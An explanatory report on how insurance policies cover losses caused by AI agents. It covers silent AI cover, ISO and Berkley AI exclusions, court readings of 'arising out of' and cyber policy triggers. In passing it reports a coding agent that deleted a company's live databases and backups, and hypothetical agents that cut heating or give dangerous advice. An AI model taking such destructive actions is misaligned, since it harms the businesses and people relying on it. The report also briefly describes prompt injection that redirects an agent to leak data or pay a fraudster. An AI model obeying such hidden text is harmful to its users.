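ISO's general liability form is clearer about data than its homeowners form. Under the general liability form, electronic data isn't tangible property, so deleting a client's files isn't property damage. A separate exclusion removes coverage for other liability for lost or corrupted data, but it doesn't apply to bodily injury. If a caterer's AI agent deletes a list of food allergies and a guest has a severe reaction, the insurer can't use the data exclusion to refuse to cover the guest's claim against the caterer.

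General liability policies can treat a computer that stops working differently from a missing file. In *Eyeblaster v. Federal Insurance* (2010), a man claimed that an online advertising company's software had frozen his computer. The company's policy excluded software and data from its definition of tangible property, but a federal appeals court still required the insurer to defend the company because the man had lost the use of the computer itself.

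But another federal appeals court had ruled for the insurer in *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), where customers complained that AOL's software had disrupted their computers. AOL's policy excluded claims for property that a faulty product had made less useful but not physically damaged. ISO's form has a similar exclusion, so a business whose agent disables a client's computer can't rely on *Eyeblaster* to get coverage.

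It hardly matters for deleted files that a general liability policy doesn't mention AI, because insurers had already decided not to cover lost data, whoever or whatever deleted it.

### How insurers dealt with silent cyber

Other policies were easier to dispute. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies, and the food company Mondelez claimed more than $100 million under its own. Their insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, because Western governments had blamed the Russian military. A New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in Merck's case in 2023, and both companies settled with their insurers.

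NotPetya became the standard example of "silent cyber", which means cyber losses under policies that insurers hadn't designed or priced for them. The label doesn't fit perfectly, since Mondelez's property policy explicitly mentioned damage from malicious code. But property insurers hadn't prepared for one piece of software that could shut down so many businesses at once.

In July 2019 Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers sell specialist cover, required every policy to state clearly whether it covered losses from a cyber event. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) says Lloyd's applied the requirement first to insurance for damage to policyholders' own property. Two later phases extended it to liability insurance and treaty reinsurance, which insurers buy to cover whole groups of their policies.

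Many insurers complied by excluding cyber losses altogether, and they also sold more dedicated cyber policies, as Lyons describes. A business could therefore know exactly what its property policy covered and still have to buy a second policy to regain cover for cyber losses. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers still define "cyber event" in different ways, and courts spent years interpreting ambiguous terms, mostly in property policies and other related types of insurance.

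### Why silent AI is harder to separate

Insurers could often identify a cyber loss by looking for an intruder or malicious code. In *Insurance of Agentic AI*, Zhu (2026) points out that an AI agent can cause a loss without either, because it may misuse access its owner gave it. Zhu separates the risk of wrong information from the risk of wrong actions. If a chatbot recommends a bad payment, a person still has to make it, whereas an agent can send the money itself.

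Leung and colleagues contrast AI with silent cyber, where insurers usually have to decide whether a cyber event caused some other loss. With AI, an insurer may also have to decide whether the AI was the cause, the tool, the product that failed or just part of the background.

Suppose a hotel's AI agent orders the wrong chemical for a swimming pool and several guests suffer burns. The model may have misinterpreted the order, the supplier may have labelled the chemical wrongly, or the manager may have approved the purchase without reading it. If the hotel's general liability policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer can pay for the guests' burns without settling which of these happened. If the policy treats AI losses differently, the cause can determine whether the guests receive anything.

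With both risks, one failure can also affect many policyholders. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for more than 80% of business deployments. A software update can give thousands of AI agents the same fault overnight, which can't happen with human employees.

Trout and colleagues suggest that Lloyd's or a UK regulator set a deadline for ending silent AI cover, as Lloyd's did for cyber. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are already replacing implied cover with express cover, while American insurers remain focused on exclusions. Both approaches make policies explicit about AI, but exclusions do so by removing cover.

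### How much silent AI exposure is there?

The most prominent estimate comes from a July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues, published by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). They estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent coverage within existing policies, mainly cyber, D&O, general liability and technology E&O.

The report shows no calculation for this figure and cites a fact sheet from Aon. Three Aon employees are among the report's many co-authors, who also include people from Anthropic, OpenAI, insurers and universities. Not all the co-authors necessarily endorse every claim.

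AIUC certifies and insures AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurance for agents was about to be big business. Aon, a broker, also earns money when companies buy more cover. Where the report compares AIUC's safety standard with rival standards, it discloses that its lead author works for AIUC.

The 90% figure is still plausible, because specialised AI policies are new and ordinary business policies are common. Trout and colleagues put the highest limits on the AI policies at $50 million. But the figure is a share of total exposure, so it doesn't show how large that exposure is or how many claims insurers will pay. The report also focuses on businesses, so it has little information about agents in people's homes.

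Other evidence suggests that AI losses are occurring but are not yet large. According to Regulation Tomorrow, one in five insurance professionals in a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher said that their policyholders had already suffered losses linked to AI. The share of policyholders with losses could be lower, because a professional with hundreds of clients could answer yes on the basis of a single incident. In *AI Risk*, the insurer Allianz describes losses as comparatively low so far but warns that they tend to lag adoption.

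Trout and colleagues report that US consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, 140% more than in 2024. AIUC's index of AI incidents, built from public data, roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. Its index of AI use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over those two years. Insurers could therefore face more claims even as each use becomes safer. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the data are too mixed to support a forecast. The data also come largely from consumer chatbots.

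Insurers may also be underestimating the problem. Trout and colleagues compare two surveys. In one, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In the other, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The comparison is only suggestive, because the surveys asked different questions about different groups. The underwriters may also have chosen to insure better-run businesses, although Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap.

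### What insurers publicly claim to cover

Leung and colleagues listed 55 threats, such as invented answers, hijacked agents and fake videos, and compared each with 26 insurance products. Fourteen of the products were designed to cover AI, six were existing types of business insurance, and six were actual or expected AI exclusions.

For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people independently decided whether the product publicly covered the threat, excluded it, left it uncertain or took no clear position. They used AI models to find sources and check consistency, but made the final decisions themselves. They settled disagreements by discussion and chose the more cautious code if doubts remained.

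| Public position | Combinations | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent or uncertain | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No position or not relevant | 969 | 67.8% | – |

The study coded public statements, not contracts or paid claims, so its numbers don't show that insurance would pay for about half of AI losses. If an insurer's website said that a product covered "hallucination", the coders counted that as express cover, even though the contract might contain conditions that defeat most claims. Leung and colleagues therefore call their count of covered threats an upper bound. More than half of the products in the study exist to cover AI, which also affects the result.

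The silent category is also hard to interpret. Nine of its 127 entries are exclusions that were expected, according to trade reports, but that the researchers couldn't confirm from public wording. The study's six existing types of insurance include cyber, technology E&O and D&O, but not general liability. General liability appears only through AI exclusions, so the study can't show how often an ordinary general liability policy would cover an agent's mistake.

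Leung and colleagues also describe a companion study that compares the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products expressly covered model drift, in which a system gradually becomes less accurate, but the study found no incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. This suggests that insurers aren't simply offering cover where the most incidents occur. The lack of drift incidents doesn't prove that drift is harmless, because public reports probably miss gradual failures that companies never announce.

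### Dana's lamp customer and her employer's clients

Dana has no business policy for her lamps. Her employer, assumed here to be a design firm, has general liability, E&O and D&O policies that don't mention AI. The firm pays the first $10,000 of an E&O claim. The table shows what each policy would probably pay, including a general liability policy Dana could have bought.

| Policy | Harm A: customer's burns ($80,000) | Harm C: leaked client files ($250,000) |
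|---|---|---|
| General liability for the lamp business, which Dana doesn't have | $80,000 | $0 |
| Employer's general liability | $0 | $0 |
| Employer's E&O | $0 | $240,000 |
| Employer's D&O | $0 | $0 |

In Harm A, a general liability policy that doesn't mention AI would suit Dana well. The customer suffered a bodily injury, Dana didn't expect it, and ISO's form treats instructions for a product as part of the product. To deny the claim, the insurer would have to find some other exclusion, such as one for professional services, and that exclusion fits poorly with advice on wiring a lamp that Dana sold. Without a policy, she owes the $80,000 and her lawyer's fees herself. Buying one after the accident wouldn't help, because it would cover only later injuries. Her employer's insurers have no reason to pay for a business they don't insure.

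In Harm C, the clients' loss is financial, so the employer's general liability policy could help only through its privacy cover. In *Travelers v. Portal Healthcare* (2016), a federal appeals court required a general liability insurer to defend a company under such cover after patients' medical records became searchable online. But in 2014 ISO introduced an endorsement that excludes claims over the disclosure of confidential information, and many insurers now use it. If the employer's policy lacks that endorsement, the insurer might have to defend a claim about personal information, but probably not one about a client's business plans.

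The E&O policy is more likely to cover the claim, because Dana held the files to do design work for the clients. If the insurer accepts the claim, it pays $240,000 and the employer pays $10,000. The insurer should also defend Dana as an employee. It may object that she used a personal agent without permission, or that the policy excludes breaches of confidentiality. If the first objection succeeds, the clients can still sue the employer for failing to supervise her, and the insurer may have to defend the employer but not Dana. She would then face a claim of up to $250,000 with no help from her homeowners insurer.

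## What do the new AI exclusions remove?

A general liability policy that doesn't mention AI would probably pay Dana's lamp customer for the burns. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to exclude such claims by attaching a short ISO endorsement. Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own, mostly for professional liability policies and policies covering company directors.

### ISO's three forms

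All three forms remove harm "arising out of" generative AI, but they change different parts of a business's cover. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces the wording.

| Form | Policy it changes | Injury and property damage | Defamation, privacy and similar wrongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Removed | Removed |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Kept | Removed |
| CG 35 08 | Separate policy for products and finished work | Removed | Not part of that policy |

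Rosanes describes CG 35 08 as a narrower version of CG 40 47, which is true for a firm that insures its products or finished work separately. An ordinary general liability policy includes cover for products and finished work, so CG 40 47 removes AI-related claims about them too. It also removes the policy's small no-fault payments for medical bills for AI-related injuries, because these payments don't apply to injuries that the main exclusions remove.

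None of the forms requires the policyholder to have used the AI. Suppose a supplier uses AI to write the safety label on a cleaning product, the label is wrong, and a shop's customer is burned. The shop's insurer could rely on CG 40 47 to deny the claim even if the shop has never used AI.

### Does the definition include an agent that acts?

Under the forms, generative AI means a machine-learning system that has learned from data and can "create content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video and code. Verisk based the definition on ones from government sources and the NAIC, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

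Suppose a small letting company asks its agent to save energy, and the agent turns off the heating in an empty flat during a freeze. The language model reads the temperature and writes a short command, which an ordinary program sends to the thermostat. A pipe then bursts and floods the neighbour's flat. The company could argue that generative AI means software that produces content for people, whereas this damage came from a decision to operate a switch. The Big "I" article similarly distinguishes AI that processes data to make decisions from AI that creates something new.

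The insurer has the stronger argument. The definition depends on what the system can do, and the model behind the agent can write text whether or not anyone reads it. The command was itself text or code, and "responses" is a broad word.

The result is less certain if the device uses a simpler kind of machine learning. A thermostat that learns when people come home is trained on data, but it would be odd to call a temperature change a response that it "creates". A court could find the wording ambiguous and rule against the insurer. The exclusion doesn't apply to a thermostat on a fixed timer, because it hasn't been trained on anything.

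Some insurers explicitly include autonomous agents in their definition of generative AI, according to the Big "I" article on Insuraviews' study of insurers' filings. ISO's list of examples doesn't name agents, but it begins with "including but not limited to", which makes it difficult for a policyholder to argue that ISO, too, would have named agents if it had meant to exclude them.

### Absolute exclusions

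In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for D&O policies, E&O policies and fiduciary policies, which protect people who run employee benefit plans. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints it in full. It removes claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" any actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI by anyone. It then lists examples, including:

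- promises made by a chatbot
- products or services that incorporate AI
- inadequate policies or training on AI
- failure to detect content that someone else made with AI

A separate part of the exclusion removes claims about what a company has told people about its AI.

Under this wording, an insurer wouldn't have to pay a claim like Jake Moffatt's, which arose from an airline chatbot's false statement about a fare. It could also refuse a claim against a bookkeeper who sent a client's money to a fraudster who used AI to imitate the client's voice, even if the bookkeeper didn't use AI.

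Berkley's definition of AI includes any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It closely follows one that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, wrote to help governments make AI policy. Berkley's definition clearly includes an agent that operates a thermostat, and probably a spam filter or a program that flags unusual payments. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, by lawyers who represent policyholders, warns that the definition could include machine assistance that companies have used for years.

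Other insurers exclude only generative AI, but their exclusions apply even when the AI has only a slight connection to the claim. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes wording that excludes damages and defence costs "in any way involving" actual or alleged use of generative AI "by the insured". The phrase "by the insured" would help the shop with the wrong safety label, because its supplier used the AI, but not a business whose own email program had suggested one sentence of a disputed message.

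### How courts read "arising out of"

Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, said in July 2026 that there was still no leading case on the AI exclusions (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). Courts will therefore start from decisions about older exclusions that use the same phrase. Crawford explains in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) that courts generally require only a causal connection, even an indirect one.

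Florida's Supreme Court took this approach in *Taurus Holdings v. U.S. Fidelity* (2005). Cities had sued a gun maker over the costs of gun violence, and the company's liability policies excluded injuries arising out of its products. Other people had fired the guns, but the court held that the injuries arose out of the products, so the insurers didn't have to defend the company. The court required more than a coincidental link between the product and the injury, but the product didn't have to be the direct cause.

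California's Supreme Court ruled more favourably for policyholders in *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973). A man filed down his pistol's trigger so that it fired too easily, then carried the gun in his car on a hunting trip. As he drove over rough ground, the gun went off and shot his passenger. His homeowners policy excluded injuries arising out of the use of a car, but the court still required the insurer to pay, because modifying the trigger was careless in itself and had nothing to do with driving.

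These cases help with an example in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), where a contractor uses AI for a single estimate on an otherwise conventional job. Suppose the job is a deck, which later collapses and injures a guest. If the AI specified too few bolts, the injury probably arises out of generative AI even though people did all the building. If the estimate was correct but a carpenter left the bolts loose, the AI was only incidental to the injury. If both mistakes contributed, the contractor has a good argument for coverage in California based on *Partridge*, but the insurer may have a better chance of denying it elsewhere.

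Courts read exclusions narrowly, partly because the insurer wrote them and most customers can't change them. The customer has also paid for broad cover, so courts expect the insurer to state clearly what it excludes. In *MacKinnon v. Truck Insurance Exchange* (2003), a tenant died after a pest-control company sprayed her building. The landlord's policy excluded injuries from pollutants, and its definition of pollutants, read literally, included pesticide. California's Supreme Court decided that an ordinary customer would understand the exclusion to mean environmental pollution, and required the insurer to cover the claim. Courts in some other states have read pollution exclusions more literally.

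Policyholder Pulse expects policyholders to make a related argument about AI. If nearly everything a business does involves AI, a literal reading of the exclusion would leave almost no cover, and courts often refuse to let an exclusion "swallow" the policy. A software company that sells AI services could make this argument now. The argument is weaker for a shop or a builder, whose general liability policy still covers claims such as a customer slipping on a wet floor.

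### Lawsuits that mix AI with other mistakes

The duty to defend may give a policyholder some help even when the exclusion applies to part of a lawsuit. For example, the property management firm whose agent told a tenant that a boiler was safe to relight might face a complaint alleging that the advice was wrong and that the firm had ignored two reports of a faulty gas valve. The allegation about the valve could succeed even if the agent had never sent a message, so in most states a general liability insurer using CG 40 47 would have to defend the whole lawsuit.

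The insurer may be able to recover some of the cost later. *Buss v. Superior Court* (1997) allows an insurer in California to seek repayment of legal fees that relate only to claims the policy couldn't have covered. If the defence cost $60,000 and $10,000 of that related solely to the claim over the agent's advice, the firm might have to repay $10,000. Courts in some other states don't allow this unless the policy provides for it.

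Describing the same mistake differently is unlikely to avoid the exclusion. In *Mount Vernon v. Creative Housing* (1996), the victim of an assault in a building sued its owner for careless security, and the owner's policy excluded claims based on assault. New York's highest court ruled for the insurer because there would have been no claim without the assault. By the same reasoning, a tenant who accuses the firm of "careless supervision" is still making a claim based on the agent's advice if nothing else went wrong.

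A victim's lawyer also has a reason to leave AI out of the complaint, because an insurer is more likely than a small business to have $90,000. The complaint might allege only that "the company" told the tenant the boiler was safe. In states where courts look mainly at the complaint, the insurer might have to start defending the case. But it could still refuse to pay damages once the evidence showed that the advice came from an agent.

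Berkley's exclusion also covers "alleged" use of AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that an insurer could invoke the exclusion merely because a claimant asserts that AI was involved. A consultant who wrote a bad report without AI could lose the insurer's legal help because the client wrongly claims that AI wrote it.

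### One injury under four wordings

The tenant's burns cost $90,000. The table shows what the property firm's general liability insurer would probably pay in four versions of the facts, assuming the firm is liable and no other exclusion applies. Berkley wrote its absolute exclusion for other kinds of policy, so the last column is for a hypothetical general liability policy with the same wording.

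| What went wrong | No mention of AI | CG 40 48 | CG 40 47 | Absolute exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrongly told the tenant to relight the boiler | $90,000 | $90,000 | $0 | $0 |
| A clerk read the agent's wrong draft and sent it | $90,000 | $90,000 | Probably $0 | $0 |
| The agent's advice was wrong, and the firm had ignored a faulty valve | $90,000 | $90,000 | $0 or $90,000, depending on the state | Probably $0 |
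| The agent only booked the repair, and the firm's engineer did it badly | $90,000 | $90,000 | Probably $90,000 | Uncertain |

CG 40 48 does not affect any of these claims because it does not exclude bodily injury. If the agent had instead emailed the whole building and falsely accused the tenant of theft, the insurer could use the exclusion to refuse the tenant's defamation claim.

In the second version, the firm could argue that the real mistake was the clerk's failure to check the draft. Crawford makes a similar point, that if an email program suggests a reply with a crucial typo, people would normally blame whoever failed to proofread it. But the dangerous words came from the model, and that connection is probably enough for CG 40 47 to apply. Human review may prevent injuries, but it doesn't restore the cover if a mistake gets through.

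In the fourth version, the insurer would have to argue that the injury arose out of the booking. That link is close to the coincidence that the Florida court said wasn't enough. The firm's position would be worse if its policy excluded claims "in any way involving" AI.

### How many insurers use the exclusions?

ISO published the wording in July 2025, and insurers began filing it with state regulators a month later. Rosanes reports that by April 2026 Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use ISO's forms or their own equivalents. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026.

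According to the Big "I" article, seven large insurers made over 60% of the generative AI filings in Insuraviews' sample from early 2026. Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28%. About 40% of the AI exclusions were for commercial umbrella and excess policies. A business could therefore have a primary policy that covers an AI injury and an excess policy that doesn't. If its primary limit were $1 million, it would have to pay the remaining $2 million of a $3 million award itself.

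Two counts suggest that regulators rarely refuse the exclusions, though the approval rates differ. Insuraviews found that regulators had approved just over 41% of filings and rejected less than 1%, which implies that many decisions were still pending. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a 23 April report by the news site The Information that regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland. The two counts covered different sets of filings. Regulators' reasons for refusing included overly broad wording, missing definitions of generative AI, and attempts to remove the duty to defend.

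The largest count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors. It found 4,078 state-level filing records for generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force, Rosanes reports. Activity peaked in February, with 413 supporting filings.

These figures count filings, and an insurer may file a form with a regulator but never attach it to a policy. If an insurance group with ten subsidiaries filed one form for each of them in 40 states, it could create 400 records without changing anyone's cover. One Rosanes headline said the exclusion was on "thousands" of policies, but the article's evidence is the same 2,369 filing records. The number of policies with the exclusion could be much higher or lower.

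AIG told regulators that claims from generative AI would probably increase, but has since said it has no current plans to use its exclusion, according to CSIS. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write ISO's forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. A founder of Testudo, which sells AI liability insurance, had predicted that 95% would adopt them immediately, but the evidence so far doesn't show adoption close to that level.

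### The insurers' case

Insurers argue that they can't yet price AI risk. The broker Lockton Re said in February 2026 that general liability insurers don't model or price it. A 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market found that insurers collect little information about how their customers use AI, and that most answers rested on opinion rather than data. Lam argues that without exclusions an insurer might refuse to cover a business at all. A roofer who uses AI only to write invoices is better off with a policy that includes CG 40 47 than with no policy.

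Insurers also cite the rise in AI-related lawsuits, but most of the cases that McMullin described to Insurance Journal concern intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection or statements to investors. They provide little evidence about how often AI causes burns or burst pipes, the kinds of harm for which CG 40 47 removes coverage and CG 40 48 leaves it in place.

CSIS stresses how much AI losses vary, from C$812 for Air Canada's chatbot to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by the AI developer Anthropic. This comparison exaggerates the difficulty for most insurers, because the settlement concerned material used to train AI models. A shop that uses an agent to answer customers doesn't face that kind of claim.

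The risk of many losses at once is a better reason for caution. In an invented example, an insurer charges 5,000 small businesses $600 a year each, collecting $3 million, and all of them use the same model. If a faulty update makes every agent give the same dangerous advice, and each business injures one customer at a cost of $80,000, the insurer owes $400 million. Selling more policies to businesses that use that model would only increase the loss.

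But CG 40 47 also excludes a claim by one customer hurt by one agent, which an insurer could pay as easily as any other injury claim. Tom's Hardware reports that Chubb has tried a narrower approach in some policies, covering certain AI incidents but excluding events that could cause "widespread" losses. This addresses insurers' main fear more directly, but a victim's compensation could then depend on whether the same fault could hurt people elsewhere, which neither the victim nor the business could easily find out.

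### The critics' case

John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October 2026 that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer said that AI often changes an existing risk and that it would be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. After the deck collapse, for example, an insurer using CG 40 47 might have to investigate which software produced the estimate and whether a correct estimate would have prevented the accident.

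Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in policies that its clients want to buy. But Doyle acknowledged that there had been very few AI claims so far. The small number of claims helps explain why insurers have trouble setting a price, though it also means they have little evidence that AI injuries are too expensive to cover.

Policyholders may also lose cover without noticing. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* warns that insurers can narrow a policy by revising definitions and application questions, even without a clause headed "AI exclusion". Several policies can then exclude different parts of the same loss. Large companies have lawyers and brokers to look for such changes, and Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* advises them to negotiate exceptions for incidental AI use and for bodily injury. A sole trader who buys a standard policy online usually has to accept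 the insurer's wording.

CSIS predicts that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI, because many businesses treat activities they can't insure as prohibited. That is plausible for a supplier whose customers demand proof of insurance. A small business may be more likely to keep using its agent without realising it has lost cover. If so, the exclusion shifts the cost of accidents without reducing their number.

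Competition may limit how far the exclusions spread. McMullin told Insurance Journal that broad exclusions could make an insurer's policies less attractive and that some insurers may charge extra for AI risk instead. Insuraviews' presenters expect insurers to write exclusions with exceptions for customers who disclose their AI use and can show records of it.

### Dana with two exclusions

Suppose Dana had bought a general liability policy for her lamp business before the accident, and the insurer had attached the CG 40 47 exclusion. Her AI agent then gave the customer the wrong wiring advice, causing burns that cost $80,000.

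| Dana's cover for the lamp business | Payment for the customer's burns |
|---|---|
| Homeowners policy only | $0 |
| General liability policy that doesn't mention AI | $80,000 |
| General liability policy with CG 40 48 | $80,000 |
| General liability policy with CG 40 47 | $0 |
| Homeowners policy with a home business endorsement | Probably $80,000 |

With CG 40 47, her two insurers can agree about what happened and both be right to refuse coverage. The homeowners insurer can refuse because the advice was part of a business, and the general liability insurer can refuse because the advice came from generative AI. If the customer's complaint describes only the agent's advice, neither insurer has to provide a lawyer.

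Dana may now be better off buying the home business endorsement to her homeowners policy. CG 40 47 doesn't change homeowners policies, so this relatively modest addition could cover an injury that a dedicated business policy excludes. She would still need to check that her insurer hadn't written an AI exclusion of its own.

Dana's general liability policy might help if the customer also claimed that Dana had wired the lamp badly. She did that work herself, so the insurer would probably have to defend the whole lawsuit. It might also have to pay the $80,000 if a court found that the bad wiring was an independent cause of the burns.

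Dana could try to recover the money from the agent's maker, but her contract may prevent it. CSIS quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which limit OpenAI's total liability to what the buyer paid in the previous 12 months. If Dana paid $30 a month under similar terms, she could recover at most $360. That limit wouldn't bind the injured customer, who never agreed to it and could still sue the maker directly.

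Dana's employer's E&O insurer would probably have paid $240,000 of the $250,000 leak of client files from her day job under a policy that didn't mention AI. With Berkley's absolute exclusion, it could refuse to pay anything. The clients might instead accuse the employer of failing to train or supervise Dana, but the exclusion expressly includes inadequate AI training and policies. The employer would then have to pay from its own funds, and if it couldn't, the clients could pursue Dana for the full $250,000.

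## Does cyber insurance cover an agent that misuses access it was given?

If the E&O policy of Dana's employer has an absolute AI exclusion, a cyber policy may still pay for the leaked client files. Leading cyber insurers have been adding wording that expressly covers AI-related incidents while other insurers exclude them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). Fenwick describes cyber policies as the most stable source of AI cover for now. But insurers wrote these policies mainly with intruders in mind, and an AI agent usually uses a login its user gave it.

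### What a cyber policy requires and what it pays for

A cyber policy pays only after a defined event, which insurers call a trigger. Beazley's *Policy wording and guidance*, from a large British cyber insurer, defines three common ones:

- A security breach is "a failure of computer security to prevent" events such as unauthorised access or infection with malicious code. Unauthorised access includes "the use of computer systems in an unauthorized manner".
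- A data breach is the "theft, loss, or unauthorized disclosure" of personal information, or of someone else's confidential information, for which the policyholder is responsible.
- A system failure is "an unintentional and unplanned interruption of computer systems" that a security breach didn't cause.

After a security breach or data breach, the insurer pays for lawyers, computer investigators and letters to the people affected. It also pays legal fees and damages if those people sue. After a security breach or system failure, it replaces lost income once the interruption has lasted a set number of hours. Under this wording, it pays to restore the firm's data only after a security breach.

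A sample policy from Chubb (2019) replaces income lost in a business interruption only if a "malicious or fraudulent" act caused the interruption. But it pays for investigations and claims by others whenever the firm fails to "properly handle, manage, store, destroy, protect, use, or otherwise control" protected information, even if nobody attacked the firm.

*How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* quotes Thomas Bentz, a lawyer who wonders whether general liability or cyber insurance should pay when an AI program injures someone. Chubb's sample policy excludes physical injuries, so a policy like it wouldn't help Dana's lamp customer, who was burned.

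### An outsider steals the agent's login

A small kitchenware wholesaler lets an AI agent read its email, look up customers and pay suppliers. If a thief steals the agent's login and copies 2,000 customer records, cyber insurance clearly covers the theft. Beazley's definition of a security breach expressly includes access with a stolen password.

The thief might also use the login to run AI models at the wholesaler's expense, which insurers call LLMjacking. A $60,000 bill from this is harder to claim. Chubb's 2019 sample policy pays for phone calls made by someone who hijacks the firm's telephone system, but has no equivalent cover for AI models. Ropes & Gray says an insurer may pay for the break-in but not for what follows, such as damage to the firm's reputation from harmful content the thief generates in its name.

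QBE (2025) announced explicit cover for LLMjacking in July 2025. In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that QBE and Beazley had drafted sublimits (lower caps within a policy) for certain AI losses. Life Insurance International reports that the sublimits are roughly 10% of the policy's value. On a $1 million policy that would be $100,000, which would still cover the wholesaler's bill. Beazley said it was still developing its terms and had not included them in any active policy, and QBE said it was "not retreating" from AI risks.

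*FT Coverage on AI and Cyber Insurance* (2026), from the insurance broker Assured, gives LLMjacking and regulatory fines as the early examples of capped losses, so the caps shouldn't reduce payment for the stolen customer records. Brokers and policyholders' lawyers worry that insurers will later apply caps to more kinds of loss.

### Hidden instructions redirect it

A web page can contain text that a human visitor never sees but an AI agent reads and obeys. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Without stealing a password, an attacker could use it to make the wholesaler's agent email the customer list to a stranger.

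The wholesaler has the better argument on whether a security measure failed. The insurer could argue that none did, because the agent had permission both to read the page and to send email. But Beazley's definition treats use "in an unauthorized manner" separately from access by an unauthorised person, so a valid login doesn't settle the question. Because the agent disclosed customer data, the wholesaler can also rely on the data breach trigger instead.

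To clarify its coverage, the cyber insurer Coalition announced an endorsement that added security failures caused by AI to its definition of a security failure (Coalition, 2024). In *How AI risk is covered*, Coalition lists the theft of customer data by prompt injection as a covered event, but warns that the list does not guarantee coverage.

Cover is less certain if the hidden text makes the agent send $35,000 to a fake supplier. The policy wording in Beazley's guide covers a payment by an insured who relied in good faith on a fraudster's instruction, but the agent isn't an insured and no employee saw the instruction. The wording also excludes card payments and payments made on instructions that nobody checked through a second channel. In April 2025 Beazley announced a revised policy that no longer requires the second check and covers transfers made "by or on behalf of an insured". The words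 "on behalf of" should help a firm whose agent made the payment.

Under CFC's Australian policy, *Cyber Proactive Response* (2025), whether a firm is covered can depend on which clause it claims under. One clause covers phishing and similar attacks "against any employee or senior executive officer", which doesn't fit an attack on software. Another covers a firm that pays a fraudster "posing as a legitimate vendor" in a first transaction and never receives the goods. That clause doesn't mention deceiving an employee, so it could cover a payment to the fake supplier.

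A crime policy might also pay. These policies cover businesses against theft, forgery and computer fraud, and here a dishonest outsider has taken the firm's money. Courts have disagreed about whether they cover payments that staff were tricked into making. In *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (2018), fraudsters made emails look like they came from the company's president, and employees sent them about $4.8 million. A federal appeals court required the insurer to pay. In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), another appeals court ruled for the insurer because a fraudulent email was only one step in a scheme that also involved phone calls and staff approvals.

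The fake supplier's fraud is closer to *Medidata*, since it worked entirely through the computer. The insurer could still object that the wholesaler had authorised its agent to make payments. Ropes & Gray warns that there may be no single policy that would fully cover frauds like the one at the engineering firm Arup, where criminals used a deepfake of the finance chief to obtain $25 million.

### It leaks or deletes data with proper access

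The wholesaler's agent might instead attach the wrong file and send the customer records to a supplier. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler expects disputes over AI tools that disclose information without a "system intrusion". The lack of an intrusion would matter if the wholesaler had only security breach cover, but a data breach doesn't require an intruder. The agent would have had permission to read the records, but not to send them to a supplier. Chubb's wording on mishandled information is even more favourable to the wholesaler.

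The insurer's best argument may come from Beazley's definition of unauthorised disclosure, which leaves out any disclosure that an owner, director or other senior person knew about or accepted. In a small firm, the owner often sets up the agent. If she chose "always allow" for file sharing, the insurer could argue that she accepted any disclosure that resulted. She would answer that she had agreed to file sharing in general and not to this mistake.

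Coverage for deletion is harder to determine and varies a good deal between policies. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS Software deleted the company's live databases and backups in nine seconds, using an access token with more permissions than it needed. The newest surviving copy was three months old. Infosecurity Magazine suggests that a loss like this may not trigger coverage at all, because nobody broke in. The table applies several policy wordings to an agent that deletes a firm's own database and takes its website down for three days. One is PLF's *Cyber Liability & Breach Response Endorsement*, a 2026 form for Oregon law firms.

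| Wording | Lost income | Rebuilding the data |
|---|---|---|
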